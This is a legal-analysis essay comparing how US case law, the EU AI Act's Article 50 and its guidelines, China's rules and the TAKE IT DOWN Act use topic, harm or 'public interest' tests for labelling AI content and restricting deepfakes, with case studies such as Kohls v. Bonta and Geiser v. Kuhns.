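The Supreme Court stated the objection to topic-based rules in its strictest form in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about road signs. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let people keep large political signs up for months, but signs directing people to an event had to be small and could go up only 12 hours before it. A small church that met in borrowed buildings broke the rules with signs telling people where its Sunday service was. All nine justices ruled for the church.

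Six justices joined an opinion holding that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, even if the government's reason is innocent. Courts must then apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive means would serve it. Justice Kagan agreed with the result but warned that the rule would endanger many sensible local ordinances. In 2022 the Court declined to apply it to a city law that treated billboards differently if they advertised something located elsewhere.

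An American copy of Article 50(4) would probably be content-based under *Reed*, because its duty to label text depends on the text's topic. The First Amendment doesn't bind the European Union, and European judges are used to weighing speech by its contribution to debate. The reasoning behind *Reed* still deserves an answer in Europe, because European legislatures can also favour or burden particular subjects.

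A labelling law also makes people say something. American courts fairly readily allow this in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. A state may compel purely factual and uncontroversial statements about what a business is offering, if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

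*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) set limits on that permission. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed centres had to disclose in their advertising that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled five to four for the centres. It held that the permission did not cover the first notice, which concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and dealt with abortion, a controversial subject. The second notice was factual, but the Court found it too burdensome, since a centre with a billboard that read "Choose Life" would have had to add 29 words in as many as 13 languages.

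"AI wrote this text" is a short factual statement, so it resembles Ohio's requirement more than California's. But *Zauderer* was about advertising. A company that sells food supplements through AI-written articles might have to accept a label under that ruling, while a newspaper would argue that its report on a council vote is not an advertisement.

Companies have had mixed results challenging laws that require them to disclose information about their own business. A district court refused to suspend a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In a climate case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements on indirect emissions and climate-related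 financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### California's election deepfake laws

The best evidence of how American judges treat topic-based AI rules comes from election cases. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one. In September, California's governor signed two laws against election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

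AB 2839 applied to anyone who distributed "materially deceptive" audio or video about an election. It covered fake recordings that were reasonably likely to damage a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received one could sue. Parody was lawful only with a disclaimer.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Judge John Mendez cited *Reed* and found that the law was content-based because it applied to speech about candidates, officials and voting equipment. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, since a fake that flattered a candidate was legal, and by speaker, since broadcasters and candidates who posted fakes of themselves faced lighter rules.

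Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. The legislature had evidence of deepfakes that deceived voters, including robocalls in President Biden's voice urging people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he thought the state could have restricted much less speech. It could have banned only lies that actually intimidate or obstruct voters, or false statements about when and where to vote. He supported the second option by citing Volokh, who sees more room for laws against lies about election procedures than against lies about politicians. The state could also have allowed only the candidates harmed to sue, or relied on fact-checking. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but the claimants' expert pointed to existing tools such as Community Notes, X's crowdsourced corrections.

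He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and horrify everyone else, so nobody could say whether it harmed the campaign. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, which had helped inspire the law, the lawyer took no position.

The judgment's discussion of the disclaimer is the part closest to a labelling duty. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the size requirement, he replied that the remaining duty would single out satire and candidates' own posts and leave more harmful fakes unlabelled, instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally. A broader duty would meet that objection but might still be struck down, because he also held that states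 must satisfy strict scrutiny when they compel disclosures outside commercial speech, even factual ones.

Mendez's order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies that sued, but not against anyone else. The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported near an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. Mendez blocked it on a different ground, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). We can therefore learn little about topic-based duties from that part of the case.

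California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers, describes briefs about AB 2655, the last filed in March 2026. It lists the case as open, with no ruling on the appeal.

### Other states and Minnesota's surviving law

Judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with Mendez. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which prohibited deceptive media that risked harming a candidate, because the law discriminated by content and speaker. In September another judge held that Montana's election deepfake law violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

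The Montana case began with mailers in which a political committee attacked legislators' voting records using AI-generated pictures of them holding pride flags, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). After three complaints, the state's own regulator concluded that the pictures were satire and had needed no disclaimer, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. The committee still had to go through the complaints and a court hearing over the pictures.

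Minnesota's law is still in force. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake of someone without their consent within 90 days before an election, or in certain earlier periods, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. A candidate for state or local office who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

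Kohls challenged this law as well, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled post. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law, in a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The judges held that Kohls could not sue because his parody label took his videos outside the definition of a deepfake. Franson could sue, but she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to challenge it. The judges did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

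The state has already lost some of its evidence on that question. The district court excluded the entire declaration of a state expert who argued that counter-speech could not cope with deepfakes and cited an article invented by ChatGPT, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The court is now holding the case for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X Corp. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge ruled X could not raise its Section 230 argument in that challenge because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election. The state's attorney general has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended claim, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

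Minnesota's law might do better than California's on vagueness, since it depends on the speaker's intent and not on a forecast of electoral harm. But judges seem likely to find it content-based, because it concerns candidates and elections, and it would then have to survive strict scrutiny. In August 2026 a different panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2026) rejected a district judge's view that Minnesota could criminalise a group's claims that certain felons cannot vote. The case did not involve deepfakes, but it suggests that even speech about voting rules, where Mendez saw room for a narrower law, is not easy to regulate.

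All of these laws went further than Article 50(4). During election campaigns, they banned or punished recordings, or required disclaimers under threat of penalties. No American court in these cases ruled on a short label for AI-written text.

### Label everything

A law can avoid choosing topics by requiring labels on all AI output, and China comes close to doing this. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on output from many kinds of service, including chatbots and writing tools, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and must keep a record. These duties apply whatever the text is about. China's government controls political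 speech in many other ways, so the neutral trigger does not indicate wider restraint.

The EU also requires providers to add machine-readable marking to AI output, whatever its topic. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt in August 2026 that the burden of such marking falls hardest on people who use AI properly, and that the threat it was meant to address never really materialised.

Critics usually object that universal visible labels tell readers very little. A website that publishes a thousand unreviewed items a day would put the same notice on a bus timetable and on an accusation of bribery. Readers would know that software wrote both, but not which one to doubt. A person who wrote an article and used AI to tidy the grammar might also have to add the notice, unless the law specified how much AI help requires one.

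A universal labelling rule makes unlabelled text more informative, because if everyone complied, readers could assume a person wrote it. Under Article 50(4), unlabelled text may be human work, AI text that an editor has reviewed, or AI text on a subject the article does not cover. The universal rule is therefore more useful to readers who want to know who wrote a text, whatever its topic, but only to the extent that publishers comply.

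A universal label still faces the objection to compelled speech. Removing the topic from the trigger resolves the problem under *Reed*, but the Court in *NIFLA* treated a law that dictates a speaker's words as itself content-based. The concern extends beyond American law. Evelyn Mary Aswad argues, in an article introduced by the Journal of Free Speech Law, that international human rights law protects people's right to receive AI output and to pass it on as part of their own speech. In her view, governments that restrict AI output must meet that law's safeguards. A universal label would be less severe than a restriction, but it would apply to far more speech than a label for public affairs, including private jokes and fiction unless lawmakers exempted them.

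### Deception or harm as the trigger

The other alternative is to regulate AI content by the harm it does to people. Minnesota tried this with a law against AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. In July 2026, MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) included a prediction that the law would be much easier to defend than California's election law because it did not restrict political speech. By 2 October, a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked it in a suit by xAI, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A temporary order does not show that the prediction was wrong, but avoiding political speech did not keep the law from being blocked. Harm-based laws may also need to draw a line around public interest speech. The TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits a specific harm but exempts images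 of adults that show a matter of public concern.

A labelling duty triggered by deception is hard to apply to text. A deepfake video shows an event that did not happen, so a court can compare the recording with the facts. An AI-written report of a council vote may be accurate and mislead readers only about who wrote it. If that counts as deception, the rule would require a label on nearly all AI text. If only false statements count, publishers would have to identify them before publishing, and they should then correct the text rather than label it.

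A rule based on harm has a similar timing problem. Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because it punished speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do damage, and the narrower laws he suggested would apply to harm that had actually happened. Actual harm can be the test for damages and criminal penalties, which come afterwards, but a label has to be applied before anyone knows whether the article will hurt anyone. A rule based on human review avoids this problem because the publisher already knows whether a person has checked the text.

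## How AI laws now use the line

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the text is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Act doesn't define "matters of public interest", so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines.

The Commission approved the content of those guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duty began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would be formally adopted once the translations were ready and would apply only from then. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

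### The text duty step by step

In the European Commission's reading, the newspaper in the playing field example is the deployer because it decides whether and how to use the AI system, even if another company controls the software. Its journalists are not separate deployers because they work under its control. A resident who uses a chatbot to write about the sale as a hobby does not have to label the text, but one who regularly earns money from such writing does. A social network that only carries other people's articles is not a deployer. A publisher outside the EU is a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will read the text.

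An AI system must also have generated or manipulated the text. Article 50(4) sets no minimum amount of AI work and has no explicit exception for light editing. The Commission gives an AI translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label because a person has reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation would need a label.

The text must then count as published, meaning that a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. The Commission takes this definition by analogy from EU court rulings, mostly on copyright. Private letters, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group fall outside it. Whether a text needs a label depends on its publication date, so an article that software wrote in July 2026 needs one if a newspaper first published it in September.

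The text must also be meant to inform the public by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Finally, it must concern a matter of public interest, which the Commission defines as one that is relevant to society at large and merits public debate or scrutiny. Local matters count. The Commission lists these topics:

- politics and democratic processes
- government administration and public services
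- courts and law enforcement
- fundamental rights
- public security
- public health
- the environment
- consumer safety
- economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate

The council's vote clearly falls within the list. The mayor's gardening prize probably doesn't, because the list, unlike the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, has no entry for the activities of public figures. The last entry is broad enough to cover almost any subject people argue about, and the Commission adds that matters of public interest can change over time and with context.

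### What the editorial exception demands

A text that meets all these tests may still not need a label. One exception covers AI use that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, such as an automated police warning about a terrorist threat. Publishers will rely far more on the editorial exception, which requires that the text has undergone human review or editorial control and that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

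For human review, the European Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its facts and sources. A spell-check is not enough, nor is a cursory approval, a review by another AI system or an editorial policy that exists only on paper.

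Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. Readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

If the newspaper's editor checked the loan against the available records before approving the article, and the newspaper names itself as the responsible publisher, the article needs no label. If a colleague then asks a language model to shorten the approved article, and the model rewrites the paragraph about the loan, the newspaper loses the exception because AI has changed the substance after the editor signed off. The newspaper can presumably regain the exception by having someone review the new version.

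The Act doesn't mention fact-checking, so a court could accept a lighter review than the Commission does. It's also not entirely clear how strict the Commission means to be with the press, because it says media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures, some of which may not include checking every fact in a routine story.

### Five examples

The Commission illustrates the test with examples but gives only the result for each. The reasons in this table are inferences from its definitions.

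| Text | Published? | Meant to inform? | Matter of public interest? | Label needed without human review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council decision | Yes | Yes | Yes: local government | Yes |
| Lifestyle website's article, partly altered by AI, on how diets affect a disease in middle-aged women | Yes | Yes | Yes: public health | Yes |
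| AI-altered report with investor information on a listed company's website | Yes | Yes | Yes: financial developments | Yes |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | Yes | No | Irrelevant | No |
| Chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No | Yes | Possibly | No |

The AI summary of the council article needs its own label even though a human wrote the article. The diet article shows that the labeling duty also applies outside news outlets. A company that publishes lifestyle content to attract customers has the same duty as a newspaper if it writes about disease.

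Of everything in the category, the investor report is furthest from politics. Unlike the confidential credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet*, it is open to anyone, and many people may use it to decide whether to buy shares. But a small listed company's quarterly sales may interest only its shareholders, and the Commission doesn't explain when a report on them merits public debate.

The chatbot's summary of the council vote may match the newspaper's word for word. But if ten thousand residents each asked a chatbot about the vote, none of the answers would count as published. Those residents would usually know they were reading AI output, because Article 50(1) separately requires providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

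The Commission also includes an AI-generated storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile. The institute can publish the warning immediately with a label, which is the better choice in an emergency, or have a responsible official review it first and publish it without one.

### Elements of the five views

The text duty combines ideas from people who disagree about how to draw the line. The resemblance doesn't show that the drafters copied them.

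The list of topics follows the view that legislators should name what counts, although this list comes from the Commission's guidelines and not the Act. Its open-ended last entry covers matters not listed, as the catch-all in California's anti-SLAPP law does. The requirement that a matter merit public debate is close to the European Court of Human Rights' "debate of general interest". But a deployer only has to decide whether a text meets that requirement, not weigh the text's contribution against the harm to the councillor.

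The questions about publication and purpose resemble the American test of content, form and context. The Commission's version gives less weight to the speaker's motives, since the criterion is whether the text is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. An article about diets and disease would therefore probably still fall under the duty even if a supplement company published it to sell more pills.

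The editorial exception gives weight to editors but also depends on the publisher's conduct. A newspaper can avoid the label by having an editor check the article properly, but not by deciding that a council vote isn't news. Fact-checking has a similar role in the English and Australian defences to defamation, but those defences also depend on what the publisher believed, while the AI Act's exception does not.

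People who think subject matter should never trigger a duty would reject Article 50's topic test, even though the article doesn't restrict what people may use AI for, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Other parts of the article come closer to what these critics want because they apply regardless of topic.

### Deepfakes

The first half of Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, whatever their subject. A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

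Suppose the newspaper illustrates its article with a realistic AI picture of the councillor and the buyer shaking hands on the playing field. The picture needs a label even if the editor approved it, because the editorial exception covers only text. The newspaper could therefore publish an unlabelled AI-written article beside a labelled AI picture. A realistic fake picture of the mayor collecting the gardening prize would also need a label.

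The European Commission reads "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include things that could plausibly exist, so an image of an invented person can be a deepfake. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake because nobody would take it for real. An advertiser's AI picture may be a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anybody. The deployer must consider children, older people and others who are easier to mislead if they are likely to be in the audience.

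The disclosure rule is lighter for art and satire. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A satirist could put the notice beside the video or in its description. This avoids much of the problem with California's AB 2839, whose disclaimer would often have filled the screen.

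The word "evidently" narrows this concession. The Commission excludes works whose nature is ambiguous to the audience, and applies the ordinary labelling rule to a deepfake that both informs and entertains. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether a subject matters to the public, but they do have to decide whether a joke is obvious, which people also disagree about, especially when the joke is about politics.

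Satirical text has no such concession. An AI-written parody of a council meeting expresses opinions, which the Commission counts as information for the public. If nobody reviewed the parody, its publisher might need to put an ordinary label at the top. A court might instead find that a parody is not meant to inform, but the Commission gives no example that settles this.

The duty to label also falls only on the deployer who made or altered the content. Someone like Elon Musk, who shared Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris without saying it was a parody, would probably not have to label it, because he only passed it on.

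The EU's Digital Services Act can fill part of this gap. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video among the measures these services may take. The provision covers fakes made without AI, but it doesn't mention text. Platforms consider public affairs when they assess their risks as a whole, so nobody has to decide whether each video concerns the public.

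### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) places a separate duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, then put them on the market. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can detect that AI produced them. They must mark even the fantasy novel and the private chatbot summary, which need no label.

The European Commission exempts spelling corrections, translations, source code and very short outputs such as image captions from marking, but it counts summaries as new content that needs marking. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A newspaper can't use the provider's mark in place of a label, because readers can't see the mark.

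Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, but deployers had no grace period. For those four months, a newspaper could have had to label text from an older system whose provider did not yet have to mark it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that these providers now face fines if they don't comply.

Independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out the details of marking in a voluntary code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. For most content, they ask providers to attach digitally signed metadata to the file and hide a watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code requires one for plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), but Bontcheva and colleagues accept that it may be less reliable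 than in very long text. To compensate, providers may restrict the detection tool for such text to verified experts.

Marking is therefore weakest for text, the only content in Article 50 whose label depends on whether it concerns a matter of public interest. A reader who suspects that a language model generated an unlabelled article may have no way to check.

### The Code's labels and editorial policies

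Under the Code, the main visual element of a label should be the letters "AI", which the deployer can place above the text, near the headline or in the publication details at the start. Readers must be able to notice the label without clicking. In tests in several EU countries, people found icons clearer and easier to notice when they included a word such as "modified". The EU therefore offers one icon for content that AI generated and another for content that it modified. A deployer may label just the AI-written part of a text, so a newspaper could put the icon on an AI-written summary and leave the human-written article unlabelled.

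Media companies that already follow editorial standards and media regulation can use their existing procedures to claim the editorial exception. Everyone else who signs the Code must have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing texts. Bontcheva and colleagues don't ask them to document each review. That makes the policy affordable for a small publisher, but the publisher may later have little evidence that anyone checked a particular article.

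The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board agreed the next day (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). By 18 November, the Code had 266 signatories (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 219 the deployer section.

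The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many marketing agencies and consultancies. A small minority are news sites, several of them Lithuanian or Greek. Newspapers may see little reason to sign if their editors already review AI-written text, since they would rarely need the label.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that an organisation has complied, but regulators then concentrate on whether it follows the Code. Organisations that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Regulators can also treat adherence to the Code as a reason to reduce a fine.

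### Who enforces Article 50

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a local newspaper with a turnover of €1 million up to €30,000. The Commission tells authorities to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate, so an editor who misjudged a borderline topic would have a better case for leniency than a website operator who ignored the duty.

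### Public concern as an exception to a ban

In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the U.S. Congress used the line to limit a crime. To convict someone of publishing a real intimate image of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online
- the person shown is identifiable
- the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the image
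- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm

For a realistic fake, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", the prosecutor must prove that the person shown did not consent to publication, instead of proving the expectation of privacy. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if that person is an adult.

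The public concern element applies to what the image depicts, not to the article or post around it. If a website put a fake nude of the councillor beside a report on the sale of the playing field, the sale would be a matter of public concern, but the nudity would not. This is closer to *Shulman*, where the California court examined the private facts themselves, than to *Florida Star*, where the U.S. Supreme Court classified the article as a whole.

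The wording is harder to apply to an event that never happened. A fake image might show a politician in bed with a lobbyist to make a point about corruption. The defendant could argue that the image depicts corruption, while the prosecutor could argue that it depicts only invented sex. Crude cartoons don't raise this problem, because the Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image.

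### Platforms' removal duty

The Act's removal duty for online platforms has no public concern element. Anyone who appears in an intimate image published without their consent can ask the platform to remove it. They must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that they did not consent, and give contact details. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

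A platform may therefore have to remove an image that is legal to publish. Suppose a leaked photograph shows a senator in an intimate situation with a lobbyist whose bill the senator supported. The person who posted it might be acquitted because the prosecutor failed to prove that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. The senator could still have it removed from a social network. A newspaper could probably keep the photograph on its own website, because the U.S. Congress exempted most sites that mainly publish material they select themselves from the removal requirement.

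The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. A platform that fails to remove an image after a valid request can face enforcement. It is not liable for removing an image in good faith based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", while accepting that the images it targets do serious harm.

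Leaving the element out makes practical sense because a platform has 48 hours to act and usually hears only from the person asking for removal, while a jury can spend days deciding whether an image concerns the public. Very few of these images have any public significance, and the harm grows while the platform deliberates. But the exceptions are likely to involve powerful people, who have the most to gain from a quick removal that nobody has to justify. Congress could have addressed this without delaying help for victims by letting the person who posted an image appeal after its removal.

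### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU ban on AI nudification covers a narrower category and has no public interest test. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for a missing label.

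The provision on adults, as Jarovsky quotes it, depends on consent and has no exception for matters of public concern, so someone who used AI to make the fake picture of the politician and the lobbyist could not defend it as a comment on corruption. A satirist could still draw the scene as an obvious cartoon, because the ban covers only realistic material.

The EU can do without the exception partly because the ban applies before anyone publishes an image. Public interest tests depend on a publication, its audience and what it adds to public debate, and none of these exists when someone opens a nudification app. The ban also restricts the press very little, because journalists hardly ever need to generate a fake nude of a real person, though they sometimes have a good reason to publish a real image that its subject would prefer to hide.

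A narrow category still requires some judgement. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company that offers a general image generator has to work out what "adequate" means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

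The ban clearly covers nudification websites, even without guidelines, yet many were still operating when it took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular sites.

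## Whether courts have drawn the line predictably

How easily deployers can apply Article 50(4) depends partly on how predictable the public interest line is. A fair test is whether a careful lawyer who knows all the earlier cases could usually say, the day before a text is published, on which side of the line a court would put it.

Predicting whether a court will classify speech as a matter of public interest is different from predicting who will win. The newspaper's lawyer might be sure that the councillor's privacy claim would fail because everyone in town already knew about the divorce, yet be unable to predict whether a judge would call the divorce newsworthy. A deployer about to publish AI-written news that nobody has reviewed can't rely on another ground, because whether the text needs a label may depend entirely on its topic.

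### Agreement on the central cases

Lawyers can predict much of what courts will treat as a matter of public interest. *Could the Hulk Hogan Case Change Journalism?*, a History News Network essay on privacy law, quotes a legal treatise that counts crimes, arrests, police raids, suicides and natural disasters as newsworthy. American courts have made exceptions for some intimate facts, such as people's health conditions or nude images, mostly when the person was not a public figure. The parties often agree about the general subject. The Shulmans conceded that road accidents were a public matter, and Justice Abraham saw no real issue about whether a surgeon's treatment of his patients was too.

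Courts can make the line even more predictable by no longer deciding for themselves what is of public interest. By the 1950s, according to History News Network, American courts often treated anything that appeared in the press as a matter of public interest. That test was easy to apply, but it protected almost nobody's privacy.

Judges begin to disagree when an article uses a public subject to expose a private person. In 1952 escaped convicts held the Hill family hostage in their home and left them unharmed. *Life* magazine later falsely described a violent Broadway play as a re-enactment of the family's experience, and the Hills sued. The U.S. Supreme Court first voted six to three for the family, and Justice Fortas drafted an opinion holding that the use of their identity was not news. Before the Court published it, at least three justices switched sides on the same facts, and the Court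 ruled six to three for the magazine in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967).

### What a count of cases can show

Individual cases like this don't show how often judges disagree. *Privacy's Double Standards* (Skinner-Thompson, 2018) reviewed American lawsuits over the publication of private facts from 2006 to 2016. It found 155 cases with 157 outcomes, since some cases had more than one. Of the claims, 28 survived, or 18%. Newsworthiness was a ground in 23 outcomes.

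A lawyer who predicted that the claimant would lose, knowing nothing else about the case, would be right in about four cases out of five. But most claims failed for reasons other than newsworthiness, which a judge has no need to discuss if another part of the claim is missing.

The count can't show whether judges agree about what is newsworthy. All 23 rulings might have been obvious, or another judge might have decided half of them differently. A claim that survives doesn't prove that the judge thought the fact was of no public concern, since the judge may only have left the question for a jury. To measure agreement, a researcher would need several judges to classify the same facts independently. Appeals are the closest the courts come to this, but appeal judges know what the lower court decided.

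In a study of fairness, Skinner-Thompson concluded that privileged people tend to do better with privacy claims than others, even though legal doctrine gives prominent people less privacy. If so, a lawyer could predict results better by considering how privileged the claimant is, but the legal test would be no clearer.

### A protest outside an executive's house

Mercedes and Pablo Caamal fell behind on their mortgage after both lost their jobs. In 2015 an affiliate of Wedgewood, a company that buys and resells distressed properties, bought their house in Rialto, California, at a foreclosure auction. The couple tried to buy it back, but the talks failed, and on 30 March 2016 Wedgewood locked them out. That evening 25 to 30 people picketed outside the home of Wedgewood's chief executive, Gregory Geiser, with help from a group that campaigns against foreclosures. The only protesters' words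 in the court record are a chant: "Greg Geiser, come outside! Greg Geiser, you can't hide!"

Geiser asked for restraining orders, and the protesters responded with an anti-SLAPP motion. He then dropped his request, which left only a dispute over legal fees. The protesters could recover the $84,150 they wanted only if the anti-SLAPP law covered the picket, so the courts still had to decide whether the picket concerned a public issue.

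The trial judge said the dispute concerned only the Caamals, and awarded $40,000 under a different law. The Court of Appeal agreed. The California Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *FilmOn*, and it reached the same result. The majority relied on the couple's own statements that they wanted their house back. Justice Baker dissented because he thought the case was close to a textbook SLAPP, with a well-funded developer, a local protest and a lawsuit that made protesting expensive. He pointed out that a volunteer legal observer had described a protest against Wedgewood's "practices", which suggested the protest was about more than one house.

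In *Geiser v. Kuhns* (2022), all seven justices of the state's highest court sided with Baker. They said the protest could be about both a private dispute and unfair evictions. In the second round of appeals, eight judges found a public issue and two did not, all on the same written evidence.

A lawyer advising the Caamals in March 2016 could easily have misjudged whether the picket counted as public interest speech. In *Mann*, an earlier case, two contractors told customers that a company used illegal and carcinogenic chemicals. The appeal court accepted that pollution was a matter of public interest but held that the statements were about one company's business practices. By that reasoning, the picket was only about one company's treatment of one couple. The state's highest court rejected the reasoning in *FilmOn* but expressed no opinion on whether *Mann* and two similar cases had reached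 the right results.

*Geiser* makes the first step of the *FilmOn* test easier to predict. Speech passes if a reasonable observer who knows the context could understand it to raise a public issue, even if it also concerns a private dispute. Judges don't defer to the speaker's account of what the speech meant, so a lawyer can predict the result of this step without knowing the speaker's motives. The protesters had asked for that deference, and Geiser had warned that speakers would invent public purposes afterward.

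The new standard is clearer partly because it is so broad. At the second step, the speech must still contribute to public discussion. The Supreme Court of California found support for this in the media coverage and in a press release that Wedgewood issued after Geiser dropped his petitions. The court said a protest doesn't need press attention to qualify, but the protesters could not have known that evening what Wedgewood would later write.

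### Different answers about one video

In October 2012 Gawker published a report on the wrestler Hulk Hogan's affair with a friend's wife, with excerpts from a video of the two having sex. Hogan, whose real name was Terry Bollea, said he had not known that anyone was filming. The excerpts included less than two minutes of the 30-minute recording and showed explicit sexual activity for less than ten seconds.

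Over the next four years the courts gave different answers about whether the video was a matter of public concern.

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Was the video of public concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Federal trial judge | Refused to order Gawker to remove it | Yes |
| April 2013 | Florida trial judge | Ordered Gawker to remove it | Gave no reasons |
| January 2014 | Florida appeal court | Cancelled that order | Yes |
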